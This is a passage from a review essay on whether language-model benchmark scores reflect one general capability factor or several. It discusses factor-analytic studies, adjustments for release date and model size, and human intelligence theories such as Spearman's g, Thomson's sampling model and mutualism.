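Creativity seems a plausible candidate for an ability separate from general capability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains, and a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. The share barely changed when storytelling, one of the six, was left out. The factor also remained after statistically controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is some evidence that creativity is not just general capability. However, if the reasoning measure is an imperfect gauge of general capability, controlling for it removes only part of that capability, and the rest could still explain why scores in the creative domains are correlated.

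*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (October 2026) used far more measures and far fewer models. Across 14 models and 950 narrow metrics, the first principal component accounts for 80% of the variance, compared with 9% when the data are shuffled. The remaining 20% is too large to be measurement error alone, but it is spread over many small components, with no clear second ability among them. With only 14 models, a second ability on which just one or two stood out would be hard to detect.

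### Why the counts run from one to eight

| Study | Models | Tests | How the study chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then a revised model | 1 general and 1 narrower factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Share of variance and accuracy of predictions | 3 components |
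| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above 1 and 85% of variance | 8 uncorrelated factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 factor |

The studies use different models, tests, rules for keeping factors and rotation methods, so the numbers of factors they found can't be compared directly. Burnell and colleagues found three abilities, whereas Ilić and Gignac found a general factor. Their studies differ in all four ways, and each difference helps explain why the results differ.

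#### The models

A factor can appear only if the models differ in the underlying ability. Burnell and colleagues' sample mixed 8 instruction-tuned models with 21 others. Instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text but better at reasoning, so the mixture helps separate the two abilities. For example, the smallest InstructGPT model scores 4.0 below the average on language modelling. If all the models had been trained similarly, the two abilities might have varied together.

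Samples with a wide range of overall ability produce a stronger general factor. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured this with an "effective dimensionality", which is 1 if one component holds all the variance and equals the number of benchmarks if they are all uncorrelated. For K benchmarks with eigenvalues λ, it is

K² / (sum of the squared λ)

Wang obtained 2.1 for 295 models on twelve benchmarks, and 4.8 for the half of those models with the highest average scores. By the formula, these values correspond to typical correlations of about 0.65 for the full set and about 0.37 for the top half.

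Part of this change is automatic. Models with similar averages differ little in general capability, so the remaining differences between them, including measurement noise, make up a larger share of the variation. But noise is probably not the whole explanation, because the second component in the top half separates reasoning tests from knowledge tests. The general factor therefore distinguishes weak models from strong ones better than it describes how the strongest differ.

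#### The tests

Adding a test can reveal a new factor or strengthen an existing one. Burnell and colleagues included three direct tests of text prediction and a closely related grammar test, and these four make up most of the language-modelling factor. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests, so they could not have found that factor even if it was present in their models. Nine of their twelve tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three composites they built to measure subject knowledge correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99.

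Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor, and that none of the tests covers spatial ability. Wang found an effective dimensionality of 7.1 in a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, which covers agents, images and writing as well as mathematics and code. That is higher than for any of the smaller sets, but far below 31.

#### The rule for keeping factors

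The eigenvalue-above-1 rule is especially lenient when the table has nearly as many tests as models. Wang gives a standard formula for the range of eigenvalues in random data. For a table the size of Maimon and colleagues', the top of that range is about 3.4, so an eigenvalue somewhat above 1 is no evidence of a real factor. The eight factors have other support, since they reappeared when Maimon and colleagues dropped some of the models, but parallel analysis might well have kept fewer.

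Parallel analysis can also find too few factors when the first is very large. If twelve tests all correlate at 0.73, the first eigenvalue is about 9 and the other eleven add up to about 3. Even if the second eigenvalue were 1, five times the average of the remaining ten, parallel analysis would reject that component because the second eigenvalue in random data is above 1. This may be why Ilić and Gignac got one factor from parallel analysis even though a one-factor model fitted badly. They note that the method gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases.

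Finding one factor by parallel analysis is therefore good evidence that the first factor is large, but weak evidence that there are no others.

#### Rotation

Whether a general factor is visible depends on the choice of rotation. Burnell and colleagues used a rotation that lets factors correlate, which divided the shared variance among comprehension, language modelling and reasoning factors. What these three have in common appears in their correlations with each other, which range from 0.22 to 0.51. Ilić and Gignac's bifactor model assigns that common part to a separate factor. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated, so any general ability had to be spread across all eight.

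The 27 tests in Burnell and colleagues' study have an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component must account for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27, or 58%, of the variance. This large general component is consistent with Ilić and Gignac's finding of a general factor. The two studies disagree about how much structure remains beyond the general factor, but their different models and tests could explain much of that disagreement.

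### Rating tasks by the demands they make

Factor analysis can't find an ability that no test measures, even with better statistics. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, argues that the method works for people because their abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. Language models change within months, and the available benchmarks cover only part of what a mind might do. Factor analysis also misses an ability that nearly all models of one generation share, or nearly all lack, because the models barely differ in it. That ability could appear as a new factor a year later, when some models have acquired it and others have not.

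In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). They fixed 18 dimensions in advance instead of deriving abilities from the scores. Eleven are broad cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The last two are how unusual a task is and how much work it involves, which can make a task harder without requiring more of any particular ability. For example, ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but need no more mathematical skill.

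Zhou and colleagues had a language model use written scoring guides to rate how much each of 16,108 questions, drawn from 63 tasks, demands on each dimension. They ran 15 models on the questions, plotted how each model's success rate changed as the demand on a dimension rose, and used these curves to determine the model's level on that dimension. A model will probably fail a question that demands much more than its level on any one dimension. Adding a model to the study does not change the other models' levels, whereas adding one to a factor analysis can change every score.

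Zhou and colleagues found that a model's levels on the knowledge dimensions depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained more in logical and quantitative reasoning and in understanding other minds. This is evidence that models differ in at least two ways, and it does not depend on a rule for counting factors.

The demand ratings also predict which questions a model will get right. A common way to score such predictions is to take pairs of questions, one the model solved and one it failed, and measure how often the predictor gave the solved question the higher probability of success. Guessing would score 50%. On questions from tasks the predictor had not seen, the ADeLe Team reports scores between 73% and 85%, depending on the model.

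The ratings cast doubt on whether some benchmarks measure what their designers intended. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were designed to test with the abilities that their questions tested adequately by ADeLe's standards. For nine of the benchmarks, the two sets did not overlap. A factor analyst who labels a factor "reasoning" because "reasoning" benchmarks load on it may therefore be mislabeling it.

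ADeLe does not show how many abilities models have, because its designers chose the 18 dimensions. Models' levels on all 18 could still rise together, which would point to a general factor. The study covered only 15 models, too few to test this well, and models such as GPT-4o and o1 are well behind those of late 2026. ADeLe is more useful for explaining a particular failure or predicting performance on a new task than for deciding between one factor and several.

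### Where the studies agree

The studies use different methods, but nearly all the correlations they find are positive. The few exceptions are close to zero, such as the −0.05 between TruthfulQA and a grammar test in Burnell and colleagues' data. None of the studies found a broad trade-off in which models that are good at one kind of task are generally bad at another, although instruction tuning comes close to producing one for text prediction. In most of the samples, a single factor or component can account for more than half of the variance, and often for 75% to 80%. It accounts for less when the models are similar or the tests are varied. Wang's figures imply that the largest component accounts for at most 46% of the variance for the stronger half of models on twelve benchmarks, and at most 38% for the set of 31 benchmarks.

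Researchers have not settled how many smaller factors there are or what they mean. The most common candidate is a division between reasoning and knowledge or language. Versions of it appear in Burnell and colleagues' three factors, Ilić and Gignac's narrower factor, Ruan and colleagues' second component and Wang's analysis of the stronger models. But the tests on each side differ from study to study, and the second component in Epoch AI's analysis, which was barely larger than chance would produce, does not match this division. A small factor found in one study is therefore not yet a reliable guide to which tasks the next generation of models will do well or badly.

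## What remains of the factor once release date and model size are removed

The main statistical objection to the general factor is that release date and model size could explain it. Newer and larger models tend to do better on every benchmark, which would produce positive correlations between benchmark scores even if the abilities had nothing else in common.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose developers release four models a year, which average 30 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 70 in 2025 on both a mathematics test and a writing test. Each model scores 10 points above or below its year's average on each test, and each year's four models cover the four possible combinations.

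| Release year | Model A (maths, writing) | Model B (maths, writing) | Model C (maths, writing) | Model D (maths, writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40, 40 | 40, 20 | 20, 40 | 20, 20 |
| 2024 | 60, 60 | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |
| 2025 | 80, 80 | 80, 60 | 60, 80 | 60, 60 |

Within any one year the two tests are uncorrelated, so a model's mathematics score does not help predict its writing score. Across all twelve models the correlation is 0.73. If every pair among twelve tests had this correlation, the first component would explain 75% of the variance, the same share that Haznitrama and colleagues found in real benchmarks.

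Date adjustment is a way to check for this. The analyst fits a line that predicts each benchmark's scores from release dates, subtracts the predictions, and repeats the factor analysis on what is left. If date explains a share d of the variance in each of two tests, and the tests correlate at r, their correlation after the adjustment is

(r − d) / (1 − d)

In the example, the tests have a correlation of 0.73 and date explains 73% of the variance in each, so no correlation remains once date is removed. If date explained only 50% of the variance, removing it would lower the correlation from 0.73 to 0.46.

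Research on ageing has the same problem. Two measures that both decline with age will correlate in a sample of people aged 40 to 90, even if the people who decline fastest on one are not those who decline fastest on the other. *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data* (Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman, 2006) demonstrates this mathematically and in a simulation, and recommends comparing people of about the same age. For AI, the equivalent is to compare models released within a few months of each other.

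### Removing model size

Ryan Kearns tested the objection with model size rather than release date. Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, covers 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters. It uses their results on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark made up of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when the benchmark was created. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and tracking objects as people swap them.

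For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, with a floor at the score that guessing would earn. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Subtracting the predicted scores from the actual ones lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, which is a drop from about 62% to 49% of the total variance across the 19 tasks. Size therefore accounts for a good part of the correlation between tasks, but most of it remains.

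Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. The argument depends on a "structured capabilities model", which adds size to an ordinary factor model. In this model, size affects several capabilities by different amounts, and each capability also varies for reasons unrelated to size. Task scores depend on these capabilities and an error specific to each task. Kearns also transformed the scores so that a straight line in the model corresponds to an S-curve in the original percentages.

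An ordinary factor model of the untransformed scores had one dominant factor, with 72% of the common variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them as abilities that appear at different sizes:

- The largest factor covers counting, simple formulas and the detection of sentiment, and it rises earliest as models grow.
- The next covers logical deduction, sarcasm and common-sense judgments about causes.
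- The smallest of the three covers tasks with many steps, such as tracking the swapped objects, and is high mainly in the largest models.

But these results don't show that size was responsible for the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a model with the transformed scores and no size term, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variance. So the transformation breaks up the dominant factor, and adding size changes almost nothing. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate with one another, and the three largest all rise with size, so their correlations may reflect some general ability.

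In Kearns's prediction test, a model's results on other tasks predicted its score much better than its size did, which is further evidence that model size doesn't fully explain what the tasks have in common. Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the top fifth of its scores from curves fitted to the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone. Using capabilities estimated from the other 18 tasks, it was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for principal components, though chance could explain the difference between those two methods.

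A close link with size would not make the factor an illusion either. Developers build larger models to get more capable ones, so size may be a cause of general capability rather than an alternative to it. Consistent with this, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that on the same leaderboard, the first principal component rises clearly with training compute, while the highest levels that models reach on the second and third hardly change. More compute seems to improve mainly what the benchmarks have in common.

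### Removing release date

Krakauer adjusted for release date across the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks. Date explained between 47% of the variance in scores (for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics) and 72% (for GPQA Diamond). The average correlation between benchmarks was nearly 0.9 before the adjustment and 0.71 after it. If date were the only link between the benchmarks, the correlation before adjustment would have been about 0.6, according to the formula above.

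All ten correlations stayed positive. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and parallel analysis still kept only that component. With four benchmarks and 22 models, the share fell from 93% to 81%. The weakest remaining correlation, 0.47, was between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, and the strongest, 0.90, was between GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Nineteen models is a small sample, but a factor due only to release date would have disappeared.

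Louis Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* reports a larger test on much newer models. It uses the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests. Each row is one model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of these configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. According to file records, Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds 59 minutes before capturing the data. These records are weaker evidence of advance planning than a public registration would have been.

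Before any adjustment, the average rank correlation was 0.79 and the first principal component explained 79.4% of the total variance. Zhu's main measure is the first factor's share of the common variance. That share is 100% by definition if only one factor is extracted, so Zhu extracted three, although parallel analysis supported only one. Their sums of squared loadings were 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance.

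An S-shaped curve over release date explained about half of the variance in scores on this factor (R² = 0.505). Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points just missed Zhu's threshold of 15, and Zhu reported the hypothesis as failed. But the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one twice as large.

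Zhu based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, taking the change from 72% to 41% as the effect of removing model size. Zhu corrected the misreading in the paper but did not change the threshold.

Other versions of the analysis gave different drops:

| Sample | What Zhu removed | Drop in the first factor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | Release date | 14.9 points |
| 89 distinct models | Release date | 24.1 points |
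| 58 configurations with known training compute | Release date | 16.5 points |
| The same 58 configurations | Release date and compute | 9.3 points |

The first factor's share drops less when both date and compute are removed than when only date is. This can happen because the share is a ratio, so it rises if removing compute shrinks the smaller factors proportionally more than the first. With 58 configurations, the difference could also be chance.

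The share before date adjustment is no more stable than the drop. It was 90.2% for the 89 distinct models and 94.5% when Zhu used ranks instead of scores, so the choice of method can change the share more than date adjustment does in the main analysis. The number of factors was more stable, as parallel analysis kept exactly one both before and after the adjustment.

### Is the factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since. On this account, developers at first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later they specialised, for example in models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer analysed the same four benchmarks separately for three periods. The first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024,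 80% for seven models from April to September 2024, and 64% for four models released after that.

Four models are far too few to support the last figure. With four models, the average correlation of 0.43 in that period is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98. A table this small would often produce a large first component even if the benchmarks were unrelated. In Krakauer's parallel analysis, with seven models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component explained 64% or more of the variance about one time in twenty. Krakauer could not run this test for the last period because it had only four models, and describes the apparent second factor as unconfirmed.

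Krakauer also ran an expanding-window analysis, which starts with the oldest models and recomputes the components each time a newer one is added. The first component's share never falls below 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. A decline of about two points is weak support for a "fall", but it doesn't refute the claim. As Krakauer points out, the older models stay in the sample and can hide a change among the newest.

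A better comparison is between the two middle periods, which have seven models each in Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis. The share fell from 92% to 77% between them. Release date can explain little of this drop because each period lasts only months to a year, but chance might explain it. In groups of only seven or eight models, it is not unusual for the correlation between two benchmarks to be 0.90 in one group and 0.73 in another.

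#### How a narrow range lowers correlations

The models in the later period may also have been more alike in general ability, which lowers correlations by itself. Suppose that every score is the sum of a model's general ability and a part specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then

G / (G + S)

where G is the variance of general ability among the models and S is the variance of the specific part. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and the specific part has one of 10, the correlation is 400/500, or 0.80. In a group where general ability varies half as much, it is 100/200, or 0.50. With four tests, the first component's share falls from 85% to 62.5%, although general ability contributes to each score exactly as before.

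Psychologists call this range restriction. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* gives the example of college students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population. Intelligence may therefore predict their success at work poorly, even if it predicts success well among people in general. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt criticised examiners for judging an entrance exam by how well it ranked the candidates who had passed it.

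Range restriction can even make a general factor appear to weaken as ability rises. Some psychologists think the factor really does weaken this way in people. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* uses simulations to explore how the same pattern can arise from the way researchers divide people into groups. When the sorting variable tracked general ability closely, the members of each group were more alike, and the first component explained less of the variance within the groups.

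For Krakauer's four benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73 between the two middle periods. The formula gives the same drop if the spread of general ability among the models narrows by about 45% and nothing else changes. Such a narrowing is plausible, because average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%, which left the best models less room to outscore the others. To show that abilities have become more independent of each other, a study would need to compare periods with a similar spread of ability, or correct for differences in spread, and use many more models.

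Zhu's data are also evidence against a collapse. At least half of the models on the July 2026 leaderboard came out in September 2025 or later, after nearly all of Krakauer's models. The first component still explained 79.4% of the variance, on twelve benchmarks that are more varied than Krakauer's four. The two samples differ too much to rule out a modest decline.

### Benchmarks of paid work

A general factor can be strong and still miss something that matters for jobs. Zhu therefore singled out four benchmarks that imitate paid work:

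- GDPval has judges compare models' work on professional tasks.
- Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- τ³-Banking requires a model to follow a bank's policies through several steps.
- τ²-Bench tests the use of software tools during a conversation with a simulated customer.

If these four benchmarks measured a separate ability, they should form their own factor, but parallel analysis kept only one factor for all twelve benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four had their highest loadings on the same one. This is weak evidence for a distinct ability to do paid work, because a test of general knowledge also had its highest loading (0.69) on that factor, and the three factors correlated strongly with one another.

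Zhu also tried to predict each of the four benchmarks from the other eleven, first using a single index, the model's average score on those eleven, and then using three factors. Zhu fitted both on four-fifths of the configurations and tested them on the rest, rotating until every configuration had been in the test group. Zhu re-estimated the factors each time so that no information leaked from the test group.

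The single index explained 77% of the variance in the four benchmarks, while release date and scale alone explained 46%. That gap is good evidence that general capability reflects more than a model's release date. Three factors explained 81%, a small improvement of 3.7 percentage points over the single index (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5). The improvement was almost the same for the 89 distinct models. It was clear on three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

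These results can both be right because parallel analysis easily misses small factors. With 96 configurations, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to pass, and the observed value was 0.91. Much weaker structure can still improve predictions, as long as it is consistent from model to model.

But the extra structure isn't specific to paid work. Using three factors also improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average. And when Zhu predicted one work benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Testing whether work benchmarks contain information that academic tests lack would require leaving out all four at once, which the paper does not do. Even that test would not show whether any of them predicts how models do in real jobs.

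The improvement also depends on the prediction method. Zhu got it with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, and with a similar linear method. Random forests and gradient boosting instead combine many decision trees, each of which sorts models by yes-or-no questions about their scores. With these methods, the three factors predicted worse than the single index on all four benchmarks, by an average of 0.23 and 0.18, several times the linear gain.

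One reason to trust the linear result more is that the tree-based methods made larger errors even with the single index. With only 96 configurations, they may also have fit spurious patterns in the additional inputs. But Zhu's plan did not specify a method, so the choice of ridge regression came after the results. The case for using several factors to predict paid work is therefore tentative, though there is strong evidence that one index predicts most of it.

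### What release date stands for

A general factor remains after the adjustment in all three studies, but it is smaller. It is hard to say how much smaller, partly because the adjustments remove real capability along with any artefact. Later models have newer training data, better algorithms and more training after the initial stage. Zhu therefore describes the adjusted analysis as a measure of what benchmarks capture beyond release date, and does not treat date as noise. Date adjustment also narrows the range of general ability without reducing the noise in each test. By the formula for range restriction, correlations would fall even if the whole trend were real improvement.

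The adjustments can also remove too little. Krakauer and Zhu both subtracted a straight-line trend, so any acceleration or levelling-off stays in the data and can still move benchmark scores up or down together. Companies also release large and small models at about the same time, as Anthropic did with the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 3, so part of the factor that remains after adjusting for date may reflect size. Kearns removed size but not date, and only Zhu's analysis of 58 configurations removed both date and a measure of scale.

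The adjusted figures suit a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, who should expect the better model's lead to vary more from task to task than the raw correlations imply. A forecaster who wants to know whether next year's models will be better at everything needs the trend that the adjustment removes.

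## What could cause the correlations, in people and in machines

Release date and model size explain some of the correlation between benchmarks, but not all of it. The rest needs another explanation, and psychologists have proposed several for the same pattern in people. These involve different mechanisms, but they can all produce similar correlations.

### General intelligence in people

In 1904 Charles Spearman compared how well boys at an English preparatory school did in their subjects with how finely they could tell two musical notes apart. Spearman found that all the correlations were positive:

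| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The pitch figures come from only 22 boys, all of whom took music lessons. The correlations average 0.61, so a first principal component would explain at least 68% of the variance.

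In the table, the correlations of Classics with the last four measures are each 1.02 to 1.16 times those of French. If one factor causes all the correlations, each correlation is the product of the two measures' loadings on that factor, so the ratio between any two columns should be constant apart from chance. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and treated it as evidence of a single cause.

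Spearman also corrected the correlations for measurement error, which makes two abilities look less related than they are. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. At a village school, ratings of 24 children's intelligence had an average correlation of 0.38 with tests of hearing, sight and touch. The ratings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25. With these as the reliabilities, the corrected value is 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. Spearman concluded that what the ratings had in common was identical to what the sensory tests had in common. That is a bold conclusion from 24 children, because the sensory tests could easily have correlated at 0.40 by chance in so small a group, and the corrected value would then have been 0.81.

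Age distorted Spearman's correlations, as release date distorts those between AI benchmarks, but in the opposite direction. At the preparatory school, age correlated at 0.76 with class rank and hardly at all with pitch discrimination. Controlling for age raised the correlation between rank and pitch discrimination from 0.45 to 0.69, because a background variable that affects only one of two measures hides part of their relationship. Release date exaggerates the relationship between two benchmarks because newer systems tend to score higher on both.

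Later research has confirmed the positive correlations many times. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the general factor (*g*) typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. It also predicts school results, job performance, income and health. Krakauer cites research in which the general factors from different sets of tests correlated with one another above 0.95, so *g* does not depend much on which tests a psychologist chooses.

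#### Broad and narrow abilities

One factor does not explain all the correlations. Spearman found that two Latin exercises had more in common with each other than with two French ones. He estimated that what the Latin pair shared and what the French pair shared overlapped by 74%, and that the remaining 26% was specific to each language.

Psychologists now arrange such findings in a hierarchy of abilities. The best-known version is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which builds on Raymond Cattell's classification of abilities and John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor studies. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes its three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as reasoning, are in the middle, and *g* is at the top.

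Ilić and Gignac count about 16 broad abilities in the current version and single out seven as the most studied:

- fluid reasoning
- comprehension and general knowledge
- short-term memory
- visual processing
- quantitative knowledge
- processing speed
- reading and writing

A general factor appears above the broad abilities because they correlate with one another. Freiesleben reports that most psychologists accept this factor as a coherent description of the data but still disagree about what it is. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity in the mind that would cause the pattern. Few dispute that psychometric *g* exists, but its existence does not establish that psychological *g* does.

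### One capacity behind every test

The simplest explanation is that people differ in one capacity that every test uses. Spearman's 1904 paper attributed the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", wording that allows for more than one cause, and deliberately left its nature open. Spearman later suggested a kind of mental energy, and other psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of neurons. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues acknowledge ample evidence that such factors matter for intelligence, but note that psychologists have not agreed on any of them as the single cause (*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, 2006).

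On this view, *g* is a cause of test scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* contrasts this with a view on which *g* is a consequence of test performance. It would then resemble a price index, which summarises prices but does not cause them. The other three explanations all treat *g* as a summary of this sort.

### Many small processes and Thomson's dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that tests could correlate because each one draws on many small processes and any two tests have some of these in common. Suppose that a test score is the sum of several independent elements of equal size. Two tests then correlate at

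(number of shared elements) / √(elements in first test × elements in second test)

The table below builds three tests in two different ways.

| Test | With no element common to all | With one element common to all |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A, B | G, A |
| Test 2 | B, C | G, B |
| Test 3 | C, D, where D = A | G, C |

Test 3 in the first version consists of C and A, so in both versions each test has two elements and any two tests share one. Every correlation is therefore 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.5, and the first principal component explains 67% of the variance. Any method that uses only the correlations gives the same answer for both versions, although only one of them contains a general cause.

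Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, did the same thing on a larger scale with dice. He used ten "tests" and 145 dice, and a test's score is the total shown by its dice. Of the dice, 109 belong to one test each, and the other 36 belong to several, but at most five. For example, two tests that use 20 and 21 dice and share five of them have a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244.

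Thomson compared these correlations with those from a set of dice that does contain a general factor. In that set, all ten tests share the same 19 dice, and each test adds some dice of its own. The corresponding pair of tests correlates at 0.236. Across the table, the two sets of correlations differ by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand test takers to tell them apart.

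Thomson and a group of students then threw the dice 36 times, with no general factor, to imitate 36 boys taking ten tests. Spearman's formula for detecting a general factor should give 1 when one exists, and Thomson's dice gave an average of 1.04. Thomson concluded only that the formula could not show whether general ability exists.

Thomson arranged the overlaps by hand, but *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, a chapter online since 2016, argues that random overlap produces the same regularity, so the pattern need not be rare in nature. If each test draws at random on a share *p* of a large pool of equal elements, any two tests will correlate at about *p*. The human average of 0.45 to 0.50 would then mean that a typical test uses nearly half of the pool, and the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found for language models would mean that each test uses 73% of it. Even then, only about 2% of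 the elements would be used in all twelve of their tests.

At 73%, though, the difference between one capacity and many shared processes becomes partly a matter of terminology. A model with a better pool of elements would do better on every test, and one could reasonably call the quality of the pool a general ability. The difference still matters to a developer, who would have to improve many separate elements to raise that ability if it comes from many processes.

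#### Objections to sampling theory

Thomson pressed this argument for decades, with little response. *A gaggle of g's* describes the dispute with Spearman as mostly one-sided. Van der Maas and colleagues list three later objections, from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although a narrow test should use few elements.
- Some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
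- Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas damage to shared elements should affect many.

None of these objections is decisive. Apparent similarity between two tests is a poor guide to which processes they use, and damage could affect an element that only a few tests need. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that researchers largely ignore sampling theory but cannot easily dismiss it, because it seems impossible to design a test that measures only one thing.

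### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. Better short-term memory, for instance, makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. They called this mutualism, a term biologists use for species that benefit each other.

The model adapts equations for the growth of animal populations. Ability *i* has a level xᵢ, which changes over time according to

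dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ sets the speed of growth and Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ measures how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew each person's limits independently, so a person's limit for memory did not predict their limit for language. When the abilities did not help each other, the final levels were uncorrelated. When every ability helped every other with a strength (M) of 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single-factor model fitted the data well. The average ability rose to about 12, although its limit without that help was about 3.

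Solving the equations shows where the correlations come from. With these settings, each final level is

(own limit + 0.2 × sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

The sum of a person's limits is part of every ability, so people with a higher total do better at everything. But the sum is not a single capacity, since one person may have a high total because of memory and another because of language.

Van der Maas and colleagues also simulated a single underlying capacity by making the limits correlate at 0.5 and removing the help between abilities. The first component explains about 53% of the variance in this version and 54% under mutualism, both well within the human range. The mutualism model also produces broad abilities below the general factor if abilities in the same group help each other more (M = 0.08) than those in different groups (M = 0.02). The correlations stay positive even when some abilities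 hinder others, as long as most of the effects are helpful.

Data on how abilities change over time can help decide between the explanations, unlike correlations from a single moment. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model described these changes better than a model with a single general factor. This is good evidence that growth in one ability predicts growth in another, but it covers only two abilities and two occasions. Something unmeasured, such as better schooling, could also have contributed.

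### Overlapping control processes

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway introduced in 2016, is a newer form of sampling theory. It divides the elements into control processes, such as keeping attention on the task, which are useful in tests of every kind, and specialised processes, which serve only one area, such as language or spatial reasoning. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain how this accounts for both levels of the human hierarchy. All tests draw on the same pool of control processes, so they all correlate, and tests of the same ability also share specialised processes, so they correlate more strongly with one another.

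Unlike Spearman's theory, this one involves several control processes, and a person may be good at some and poor at others. Kovacs and Conway therefore argue in *What Is IQ?* that the positive correlations do not require general intelligence, and that IQ is an index that emerges from the separate processes. The theory is easier to connect to research on attention and memory than Thomson's unidentified elements are. But the same difficulty remains, because a large pool of control processes that every test uses could produce exactly the same correlations as a single capacity.

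The explanations separate more clearly when someone trains one skill and measures the others.

| Explanation | Expected effect of training one skill |
|---|---|
| One capacity | Everything improves if the training raises the capacity; otherwise the other skills hardly change |
| Sampling | Tests that use the trained elements improve |
| Mutualism | Other abilities grow faster afterwards |
| Process overlap | Many tests improve if control processes do; otherwise only similar tests improve |

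### Deep and contingent worlds

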